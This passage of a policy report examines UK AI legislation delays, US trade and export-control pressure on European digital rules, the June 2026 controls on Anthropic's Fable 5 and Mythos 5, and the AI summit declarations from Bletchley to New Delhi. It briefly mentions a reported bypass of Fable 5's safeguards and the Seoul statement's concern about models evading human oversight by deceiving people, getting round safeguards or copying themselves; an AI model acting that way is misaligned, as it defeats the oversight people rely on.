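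Smith, who opposes the change, says it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. A model and its developer could come within the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or data centre uses the model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from recurring, and reports that further regulations and a consultation will follow. Both accounts can be true, since a broad power can have a limited official purpose, and much will depend on those regulations.

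The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the government was still promising to pass the bill on 30 November. The bill deals with cyber security, so it is a poor basis for rules on biological weapons, discrimination or loss of human control.

### Burnham's order of priorities

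Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that humans must remain in control of AI. He quoted a letter in which AISI warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though AISI was highly uncertain about this. AISI also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

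Burnham indicated, when asked about an AI bill, that agreement on international principles should come first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported on 2 December that the government had no timetable for a bill. Burnham hopes to secure the agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, at the G20 summit in November 2027. He accepted that governments might have to introduce safeguards before then. If the government waited for the summit, its bill would come more than three years after Labour promised one. A general election is due by August 2029.

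Britain has good reason to seek an international agreement, since American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models and no country can control the open ones alone. But Burnham's principles include prompt incident reports and independent checks on developers. California and the EU already require reports of serious incidents, without having waited for a global agreement, and Britain could do the same while it negotiates. For now the government is relying on funding, with another £500 million in its latest budget for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

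### Whether the UK follows Washington

If the UK were simply following the US, its policy should change after American policy does. The table tests this against its main decisions.

| UK decision | Closest to | Did US policy change first? |
|---|---|---|
| No general AI law | US | No, the UK chose this by 2023 |
| Delay to the frontier bill | US | Partly, but the bill was already late when Trump took office |
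| Refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration, February 2025 | US | The US also refused |
| Renaming the AI Safety Institute to emphasise security, February 2025 | US | No, the US renamed its own institute in June 2025 |
| Ban on using AI to make intimate images of people without consent | EU | No, and the British ban also came before the EU's |
| Proposed cyber powers over AI developers | EU | No, US testing remains formally voluntary |
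| Global standards for frontier AI through the G20 | Neither | No, Trump opposes limits |

The strongest evidence for the claim is the Guardian's report that ministers delayed the bill to align with Trump. The bill was the one British policy that had been moving towards the EU's approach. But ministers also had domestic reasons to wait. They had adopted the growth plan a week before Trump's inauguration, and the later dispute over copyright had little to do with the US government.

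Events in 2026 fit the claim less well. Neither the return of US testing in June nor the Senate negotiators' draft bill in September led Britain to introduce a bill. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Burnham called for a single set of global standards at the United Nations that month, hours after Trump told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence. Yet Burnham has avoided an open break with Trump. At the November hearing he called for global "guardrails" and credited the word to Trump, according to a transcript published by Byrne (2026) in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

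Britain has also not joined every effort to go further than Washington in regulating AI. Wingate (2026) reported in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* that, by 22 September, Britain had not signed a Finland-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release.

The UK government was already inclined to wait, and US policy probably made it easier to postpone the frontier bill. US policy does not explain Burnham's push for global rules. Its effect on the postponement is hard to measure because Britain depends on American models, so ministers can avoid a policy they expect the US government to dislike without any American official threatening them.

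## How Washington uses trade and technology as pressure on European rules

The Trump administration has used or threatened tariffs, visa bans and limits on American technology in disputes with Europe. Nearly all its public demands about digital rules concerned online platforms and taxes, not the AI Act. Its main targets were:

- the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that stops the largest platforms from favouring their own services over competitors';
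- the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that makes online platforms deal with illegal content and makes the largest ones reduce wider risks to society;
- digital services taxes, which some countries charge on the revenue of large technology companies. France's rate is 3% and Britain's is 2%.

### Tariff threats and Section 301

On 21 February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum telling officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and rules that burden American companies. At the time he could impose tariffs almost overnight by declaring an emergency under a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Supreme Court ended that use of the law in February 2026. According to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026), a law firm briefing, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) then turned to Section 301 of the Trade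 Act of 1974, which is slower:

1. USTR opens an investigation and asks the foreign government for consultations.
2. It collects written comments and usually holds a hearing.
3. It decides, normally within a year, whether the foreign practice is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce.
4. If so, it can impose tariffs on goods, or fees and restrictions on services.

The retaliation can fall on industries outside the dispute. Feng (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes a trade specialist who expects European exporters with no link to technology to bear much of the cost. In June 2026, for instance, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital tax. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported a similar threat against EU countries planning new digital taxes.

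USTR had already threatened European service companies in December 2025. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* reported that USTR named SAP, DHL and the AI developer Mistral, among others, as possible targets that enjoyed free access to the American market. The threat was a response to digital taxes, not the AI Act.

The dispute grew in July 2026. By 21 July, members of Congress wanted a Section 301 investigation of the DMA and the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later, the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). On 24 July, Trump announced an investigation of EU trade practices,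 promised "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines on American companies would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

A presidential post does not open a Section 301 case, and it is unclear whether USTR ever formally opened this one. In March 2026 USTR started an investigation covering the EU and 15 other economies, but it concerned excess manufacturing capacity. The threat was still credible. On the day of the Google fine, about five months after the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration announced Section 301 tariffs on more than 60 countries, accusing them of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

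American technology companies had lobbied for action against the DMA. CCIA's *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025) asked the US government to get the EU to reconsider the law's "arbitrary thresholds". CCIA is an industry group whose members include Google and Amazon. In April 2026 Greer said the US was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", according to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026). ITIF is a think tank that favours retaliation.

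The threats therefore got the US government a conversation about the DMA, but they did not stop the Google fine three months later. They may have reduced it, since the DMA allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and this one was well under 1% of the turnover of Google's parent company. But the Commission rarely fines companies anywhere near the maximum, so the amount alone is weak evidence that the threats had an effect.

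### The August 2025 joint statement

The EU and the US reached a political deal on trade in July 2025 and published a joint statement on 21 August. The US offered to limit its tariffs on most EU goods to 15%, half the rate Trump had threatened. The EU agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods and said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy and $40 billion of American AI chips.

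The July deal did not mention digital taxes or regulation, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. In the August statement, both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge firms such as Netflix for their traffic. The statement did not name the AI Act, the DMA or the DSA.

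The two sides disagreed almost immediately over what they had promised. The Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. On 25 August Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries with digital taxes or laws on digital services and markets, and to restrict their access to American chips. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, offered in Brussels to work on US steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU found a more "balanced" approach to digital rules. Those tariffs stood at 50% and were imposed under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports on national security grounds. The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers did not affect them.

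Chips give the US a second form of leverage, because Europe needs them for its planned AI data centres. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited exports of advanced chips to many EU countries. The Trump administration repealed it and made access to chips part of a trade deal. *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?* (Chhangani and Kumar, 2025) describes the EU's promise to buy $40 billion of chips as the rule's replacement.

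### The US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal

Britain signed the Tech Prosperity Deal with the United States on 18 September 2025, during Trump's state visit. The deal was a legally non-binding memorandum of understanding that covered AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. On AI, the governments agreed to promote "pro-innovation" policies and have their testing institutes work together. American technology companies announced about £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time.

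The memorandum was to take effect only alongside substantive progress on the broader trade deal that Britain and the US had announced that May. This made it easy for the US government to put pressure on Britain. The US suspended the memorandum in December 2025, and British and American newspapers reported that American officials were frustrated by slow progress on trade. The reported disputes were about food standards, rules for industrial goods and the digital services tax. None of the main reports said that the US had asked Britain to drop its AI bill.

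The suspension probably had little immediate effect on the companies' investments, which did not require a government memorandum. It mattered more to ministers, who had presented the deal as proof that Britain had a special place in American technology policy.

### Visa bans

US immigration law lets the secretary of state keep out a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm US foreign policy. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that he would use this power against foreigners who, in his view, censored Americans.

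On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The others ran organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed, Clare Melford, Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he would extend the list if others did not "reverse course". Ahmed was already a permanent US resident, and a judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

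Breton had also been responsible for the AI Act when the Commission proposed it, but American officials objected to his role in the DSA and to a letter he had sent Elon Musk about content on X. He no longer had any say over EU law, so his visa ban is more likely to influence officials and researchers who still work on these rules and expect to visit the United States or take a job there.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

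The export controls of 12 June 2026 cut Europeans off from two frontier models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company then withdrew for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order, and a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). According to a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

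Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said the bypass revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

French politicians from several parties saw the order as proof that the US could switch off Europe's technology. In *The Anthropic episode*, the law professor Christakis argues that Europe was probably not the target. American officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone. Export controls, which apply to foreigners, were the only legal power they could use immediately to force the company to act. The emergency powers law would have required Trump to declare an emergency with a foreign source, and the Defense Production Act is better suited to making companies produce things than to taking a product off the market.

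This is a convincing account of the first two weeks, when Americans had no access either, but it fits the last few days less well. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), while Europeans still had to wait. Downing Street had asked for an exemption for Britain and was told there was "zero chance", and the EU was negotiating with the White House over access (The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026)). Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos with the EU's cybersecurity agency only days before the order.

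The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and companies no longer need a licence to export the two models, as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the US government and work with it on procedures for future models. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

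None of these conditions concerned European law, so the order is poor evidence that the US uses access to models to change EU rules, although it does show that the US could. On Europe's dependence, Chhangani and Kumar report that the United States produced about 40 large foundation models in 2025 and the EU about three, while American cloud companies supported some 70% of European digital services.

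Any future threat of this kind would have a drawback for the US government, because it would encourage Europe to rely less on American technology. The Commission's spokesman said that security measures "should not be discriminatory against partners", and the Commission treated the order as another reason for Europe to develop its own technology (Bertuzzi, 2026, in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, from the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, describes an EU plan to reduce its dependence on American technology and says that the order reinforced European doubts about the United States. Cutting off access once may have made doing it again less effective, though Europe will need years to build alternatives.

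### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that coordinate their supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. The State Department launched it in December 2025. Britain signed its declaration at the start and India joined in February 2026. The EU took part in the first meeting as a guest. The Netherlands also attended but did not sign then, although it is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines.

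The declaration is not binding. It offers members closer cooperation on investment and supplies. Members are expected to protect sensitive technology and depend less on unreliable suppliers, which in practice mainly means Chinese ones. The declaration does not call for changes to their AI laws. CEPA points out that the US needs European companies such as ASML to compete with China, so the dependence is partly mutual. This may be one reason the US has in this case offered Europeans membership of a group instead of threatening tariffs.

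### Which measures were aimed at the AI Act

The US made one clear official demand about the AI Act. In April 2025, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission objecting to the draft Code of Practice for general-purpose models. No known tariff threat accompanied the letter. Most of the large American developers signed the final Code, which kept its safety chapter.

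| Measure | US legal power | What the US wanted | Aimed at the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter on the Code of Practice, April 2025 | None needed | Changes to the draft Code | Yes |
| Joint statement, August 2025 | Emergency tariffs, later struck down | Purchases, lower EU tariffs, no network fees | Not by name |
| Steel and aluminium offer, November 2025 | Section 232 | A "balanced" approach to digital rules | Not by name |
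| Suspension of the UK technology deal, December 2025 | None needed | Wider trade concessions | No |
| Visa bans, December 2025 | Immigration law | An end to what it calls censorship | No |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | None needed | Secure supply chains | No |
| Threats over fines and digital taxes, 2025–26 | Mainly Section 301 | No more fines or taxes on American companies | No |
| Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export controls | Security commitments from Anthropic | No |

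American politicians also criticised European AI rules in speeches, and a general demand about "digital rules" could include the AI Act. A European official who wanted to calm a trade dispute might have offered to change the Act without waiting for a specific request. But the US made its heaviest threats over fines and taxes, which directly cost American companies money, and nobody had yet been fined under the Act's high-risk duties.

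### Did US pressure delay the EU's high-risk duties?

The best evidence that US pressure influenced the Commission is a Financial Times report of 7 November 2025, which said the Commission was considering pausing parts of the AI Act under pressure from the US government and large technology companies. A senior EU official told the newspaper that the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the Act. The Commission proposed a delay twelve days later.

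The timing looks less suspicious over a longer period:

| Date | Event | Cause it supports |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi's report for the Commission criticises the burden of EU technology rules | Competitiveness |
| April 2025 | European standards bodies say their work will run into 2026 | Late standards |
| April 2025 | The US objects to the draft Code of Practice | US pressure, but on other duties |
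| June 2025 | Commissioner Henna Virkkunen says the EU could postpone parts of the Act if standards are late | Late standards |
| July 2025 | More than 40 European companies ask for a two-year pause | European business |
| September 2025 | Draghi calls for a pause to the high-risk rules | Competitiveness |
| 7 November 2025 | The Financial Times reports US pressure | US pressure |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the delay | |
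| 24 November 2025 | Lutnick links steel tariffs to digital rules | None, since it came after the proposal |

Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, published his report two months before Trump won the 2024 election. Virkkunen discussed a delay five months before the Financial Times report. US pressure in the autumn therefore can't have given the Commission the idea of a delay, though it could have made it more willing to act on it.

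American pressure was probably not the main cause of the EU's delays and exemptions, because the EU did not give way where the US complained most. It kept the timetable for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are American, and went on enforcing the DMA. The rules it delayed also cover European makers of medical devices, lifts and hiring software. It gave the largest exemption to machinery, after European manufacturers had lobbied for it.

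Late standards explain more of the delay to the AI Act than US pressure does. The Commission's first proposal tied the new start date to the completion of standards and guidance, which would make little sense if the aim were to satisfy the US government. The EU had also postponed product rules for similar reasons before Trump's return. In 2023 it gave makers of medical devices several more years to meet a new law, partly because there were too few approved bodies to assess their products. So there was a good chance of some delay to the AI Act whoever was US president.

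But the shortage of standards does not explain some parts of the Omnibus, such as the lighter duties for growing companies or a delay that continues even if the standards are ready early. Concerns about competitiveness explain these parts better. Those concerns are partly linked to US policy, since Trump's cuts to AI regulation strengthened the European argument that strict rules would drive investment to the United States. American policy could therefore influence the EU without any demand or threat.

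Dated drafts of the Omnibus and records of the Commission's meetings with American officials could largely settle how much US pressure influenced the high-risk delay. If the delay entered the drafts soon after American officials asked for it, or grew longer after a tariff threat, that would suggest US pressure was important. If Commission officials had already agreed on its length because the standards were late, the US would have had little influence. The public evidence suggests that late standards and European lobbying were the main causes. American pressure may have contributed, but the evidence for this is largely one news report and the order of events.

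### Did US pressure delay the UK's AI bill?

There is better evidence of motive for Britain than for the EU, but no known American demand on Britain. Unnamed Labour sources, describing the government's own reasons, told the Guardian that the bill's delay was linked to the Trump administration. Nobody has described the EU's reasons as directly. But some of the sources may have preferred to blame Trump rather than admit that ministers disagreed about the bill.

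Ministers missed their original target of Christmas 2024 before Trump took office, but after he had won the election. They could therefore have been waiting to see what he would do. Four other events could also explain the delay:

- In January 2025 the government adopted a plan that put growth first in AI policy.
- By June 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wanted a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, a subject on which musicians, publishers and AI companies were in open conflict.
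- Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, so a new minister had to decide what to do with his plans.
- In July 2026 Andy Burnham became prime minister and moved responsibility for AI out of the technology department.

These causes can be partly separated by looking at what happened when each one changed. If fear of Trump had been the main obstacle, the bill should have become easier to publish in June 2026, when he signed an order inviting developers to let the US government test frontier models before release. The UK government still did not introduce a bill. The suspension of the technology deal is harder to interpret. Ministers had less to lose once the US stopped cooperating, but they had a reason to avoid new disputes while they tried to revive the deal.

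The copyright dispute is also only a partial explanation. It can account for the delay to Kyle's larger bill, but ministers could have gone back to the narrow one at any time. Changes of minister can explain a delay of months, but not one of more than two years. No single cause explains the whole delay. Most likely, concern about Trump contributed to the first postponement, and domestic disputes and a lack of urgency then kept the bill off the agenda.

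Drafts of the bill from late 2024 and ministers' letters about them would best show whether the bill was ready when ministers held it back, and whether anyone gave the US as the reason. The government normally transfers such papers to the National Archives after 20 years, so historians may have to wait until the 2040s unless a committee or a former minister publishes them sooner.

### How far the two sides' aims overlap

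Some researchers think the trade disputes hide how much the US and Europe agree on AI. GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"* describes a December 2025 visit to Paris and Brussels by three American state legislators, a Republican from Utah and Democrats from Virginia and Massachusetts. They arrived thinking Europe cared mainly about heavy regulation, but met many officials who wanted to simplify it. The report found the most agreement on protecting children and banning a few unacceptable uses of AI.

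It also questions whether the AI Act explains Europe's weakness in AI, since many of the Act's duties did not yet apply. The more immediate problems it lists are fragmented capital markets, expensive energy, and a lack of computing power and skilled staff. This undermines a common American argument against the Act and the hope of some European companies that a delay would help them catch up.

Government plans show a similar overlap. CEPA notes that Trump's AI Action Plan and the EU's own plan both aim to speed up the use of AI in public services and the granting of permits for data centres. Both also support regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under relaxed rules. CERRE, whose study had support from Amazon and Microsoft among others, finds much the same policy aims in every jurisdiction it examined, including preventing harm, promoting innovation and protecting national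 security. Governments differ in how they rank these aims and in how much control they want over the industry.

The visit provides limited evidence, because three legislators who already specialised in technology are not typical of American politicians. But "US innovates, Europe regulates" still describes neither side well. American states have passed laws on frontier models. The federal government now tests these models for dangerous cyber abilities, and the EU requires developers to assess the same abilities.

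However, shared aims have done little to calm the trade dispute, because it is mostly about fines and taxes. A common policy on chatbots for children would not settle whether the Commission can fine Google or whether France can tax it. The US could also win every argument about fines and taxes without any change to the AI Act.

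## What governments signed at the AI summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments endorsed legally non-binding declarations at four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026. At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, they described how the most capable models could cause severe harm. In Paris and New Delhi, they left this out and dealt mostly with access to AI, jobs, energy and growth. The United States and the UK endorsed the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi but refused to endorse the one from Paris.

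### How a summit declaration is made

The host government drafts the text, and officials from the invited countries negotiate over it for weeks. They put brackets around passages they can't agree on and leave those for the leaders to settle at the summit, as Worldcrunch explains.

The EU has an extra procedure, because the European Commission endorses a declaration on behalf of all 27 member states. Two documents, the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) and the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025), show how it handled the Paris text:

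1. On 19 November 2024 the Commission told the member states that it intended to take part and endorse the result.
2. On 2 December the member states authorised it to negotiate.
3. In January 2025 the Commission showed drafts to national officials at three meetings and collected their comments.
4. On 4 February it submitted the final version.
5. On 6 February all the member states voted in favour, in writing.

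The summit opened four days later. By then, a change to satisfy the US or the UK would probably have meant asking all 27 governments again.

India also had its text nearly ready before its summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that EU officials received on 10 February 2026. It matches the final declaration apart from small corrections and the list of endorsers. India published the declaration late on 21 February, a day after most people expected it, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). India probably spent the last days collecting endorsements.

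Governments can endorse a declaration without their parliament's approval, and they face no penalty for ignoring it. They can also join late, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration in October 2024. The texts are therefore mainly useful as evidence of what governments were willing to agree on in public.

### The four texts compared

| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
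|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union on the day | 86 countries and two organisations on 21 February |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| UK | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Severe risks | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Chemical and biological weapons, models that evade human oversight | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
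| Testing | Developers should test their models for safety | Governments promote outside evaluations and share test methods | Nothing on safety testing | A voluntary library of tools and benchmarks |
| Follow-up | Another summit in 2024, support for safety research | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit | UN talks and a UN scientific panel | No date or meeting |

The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley Declaration and once in the Paris statement, where it refers to the reliability of information. Neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the New Delhi declaration. The closest passage is about the importance of deepening "our understanding of the potential security aspects". Word counts are a crude measure, but the New Delhi text also doesn't mention the concern that AI could cause a catastrophe.

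### What governments agreed at Bletchley and Seoul

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, identifies cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas where frontier models cause most concern. Harm could come from people who deliberately misuse a model, or from a model that does not act as its developers intended. The declaration places most of the responsibility for safety on developers. The governments that endorsed it promised to study the risks together and write risk-based policies, which could differ from country to country. That flexibility probably helped China, the EU and the United States endorse the same text.

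A separate document, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), covered testing by governments. Ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, supported it on the summit's second day. China did not take part. British MPs had this agreement in mind in 2024, when they worried that AISI could not test some models before release.

The same ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. They also said they wanted an international network of AI safety institutes, which became the Network. The next day, ministers from a larger group endorsed a longer statement. Mexico and New Zealand, which had not signed at Bletchley, endorsed it, but the Bletchley signatories Brazil, China and Ireland did not.

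Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all the Seoul texts. The ministers' statement has the most precise wording on severe risk of any summit document. It names two abilities that could make a model dangerous:

- giving terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons;
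- evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission.

Biden's 2023 order had named much the same dangers, and the EU's Code of Practice later covered them. The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They wanted proposals ready before the Paris summit.

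The ministers had raised the question of thresholds, the hardest in frontier regulation, but France, the next host, had other priorities. The Paris statement contains no thresholds, and governments have not agreed on any since. The EU's Code lets each developer set its own limits, and the US government keeps its cyber benchmarks secret.

### The Paris statement and Vance's speech

France wanted the Paris summit to be broader than the first two. Its five topics were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The leaders in Seoul were calling the Paris meeting the "AI Action Summit" in May 2024, eight months before Trump took office, so the change can't have been a response to him.

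The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) announced a platform to support AI projects in the public interest, an observatory to track AI's energy use and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. On safety, the endorsers praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and said they "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not renew or add to those commitments.

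Vice President JD Vance spoke on 11 February, during his first foreign trip in office. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has him telling the leaders that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity" instead of AI safety. He made four main points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the US wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off.
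- AI had to stay free of ideological bias and censorship.
- AI would make workers more productive and would not replace them.

Vance asked for international rules that would help AI develop, and wanted Europeans in particular to be more optimistic. But he warned that the US would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. He criticised the Digital Services Act and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which he said imposed endless legal costs on small firms. Over the next 18 months, the US made trade threats on similar grounds.

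Vance also warned against technology from authoritarian governments while China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, sat a few yards away, according to the Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI*. Vance left before Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, spoke. President Emmanuel Macron told the remaining audience that he too wanted less red tape, but that people would not trust AI without regulation, DW reported.

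The United States gave no official reason for refusing to endorse the statement, according to the Law Gazette. American officials reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. None of these objections concerned the AI Act. Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union as endorsing the statement on the day, and the number of countries later rose to 61, according to Climate Action.

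### Was the UK following Washington?

Britain's reason was almost the opposite of the American one. The government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported. A spokesperson added, "This isn't about the US".

The text gives this explanation some support. France had dropped the Seoul wording on weapons and loss of control, and a footnote limited the statement to civil uses of AI. British ministers were also shifting their focus towards security in general, and days later they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, had urged countries not to sign because it too found the text vague.

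The UK also endorsed several other agreements in Paris. Feryal Clark, then the AI minister, told Parliament that they covered cybersecurity, AI's effect on the workforce and sustainability. The UK's decision to sign the one on sustainability suggests that it was not simply copying the US.

But ministers never explained what they wanted to change. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell which part of the statement the government disagreed with. In April 2025, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. The minister, Lord Vallance, offered to write to her with the details, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025). Another minister, Twycross (2025), answered a similar question by letter that July. She repeated the February explanation almost word for word and named no passage.

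Downing Street's claim that it was "not aware of the US reasons or position" is also hard to take literally. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) cites reports, from before the refusal was confirmed, that the UK would not sign after the US raised concerns about the wording. Britain also had a clear motive to stay close to the US, since Trump had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it kept open the chance to work with American partners. The law firm Pinsent Masons thought the refusal might be more a signal to the market and trade partners than a major change of policy.

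The UK and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, although it did little to meet the objections the UK had raised in Paris. The declaration has a short section on secure AI, which the Paris statement lacked, but it does not mention national security or use the word "governance". If the UK had refused the Paris statement mainly for its stated reasons, it would probably have refused this one too. A change of government can't explain the difference, because Keir Starmer was prime minister both times.

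This is only one case, and there are other possible explanations. Ministers may have thought the section on security was enough, wanted to avoid more of the criticism they received after Paris, or not wanted to offend India. Still, I think the American refusal probably influenced the British one, because the UK's objections look real but too weak to have decided the matter alone. The British edits to the French drafts would show how hard ministers tried to fix the text before giving up on it.

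### Why the United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration

The number of endorsers depends on the date:

| Date | Countries | Organisations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 February 2026 | 86 | 2 | 88 |
| 24 February 2026 | 89 | 2 | 91 |
| Later list, undated | 90 | 2 | 92 |

The first figures come from Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined the New Delhi Declaration over the next three days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The last list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), adds Colombia. The two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

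The declaration avoids almost everything that the United States reportedly disliked in Paris:

| Reported American objection | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusivity and diversity | "Inclusive" in the title, with passages on gender equality and linguistic diversity | Neither "inclusive" nor "diversity" appears |
| The environment | "Sustainable" in the title | Energy-efficient AI, with no mention of sustainability or climate |
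| Multilateral cooperation | Support for UN talks and a UN scientific panel | No UN process, and respect for "national sovereignty" |

The declaration also contains the word "voluntary" ten times. In the section on security, the endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", which was close to the Trump administration's policy at the time. Most of the projects it mentions are separate from the declaration, and governments only "take note" of them. They include a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy.

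The US also had commercial and strategic reasons to support India. Under the AI Action Plan, it aimed to sell American AI to friendly countries, and India joined Pax Silica, the US-led supply chain group, in the same month as the summit. Refusing to sign India's declaration would have been awkward and achieved little, because signing it did not require the United States to do anything.

India may well have worded parts of the declaration to suit Washington, but it also had its own reasons to prefer voluntary measures and national sovereignty, and it had to satisfy many other governments. Russia, Ukraine, Iran, Israel, Cuba and China all endorsed the text, so it is unlikely to contain much that any of them would find difficult to accept.

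The EU also endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The European Commission presented this as a way to strengthen global AI governance in *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), though most of the announcement was about European technology projects and links with Indian workers. The EU has endorsed every summit declaration, including those that omit the severe risks covered by its AI Act. It seems to treat the summits as diplomacy and to rely on the Act for its rules.

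### What the companies promised

Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. They came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, and the UK government called this range a world first. Each company promised to

1. publish a framework that explains how it measures the risks of its frontier models;
2. set thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable, with advice from governments and their AI institutes;
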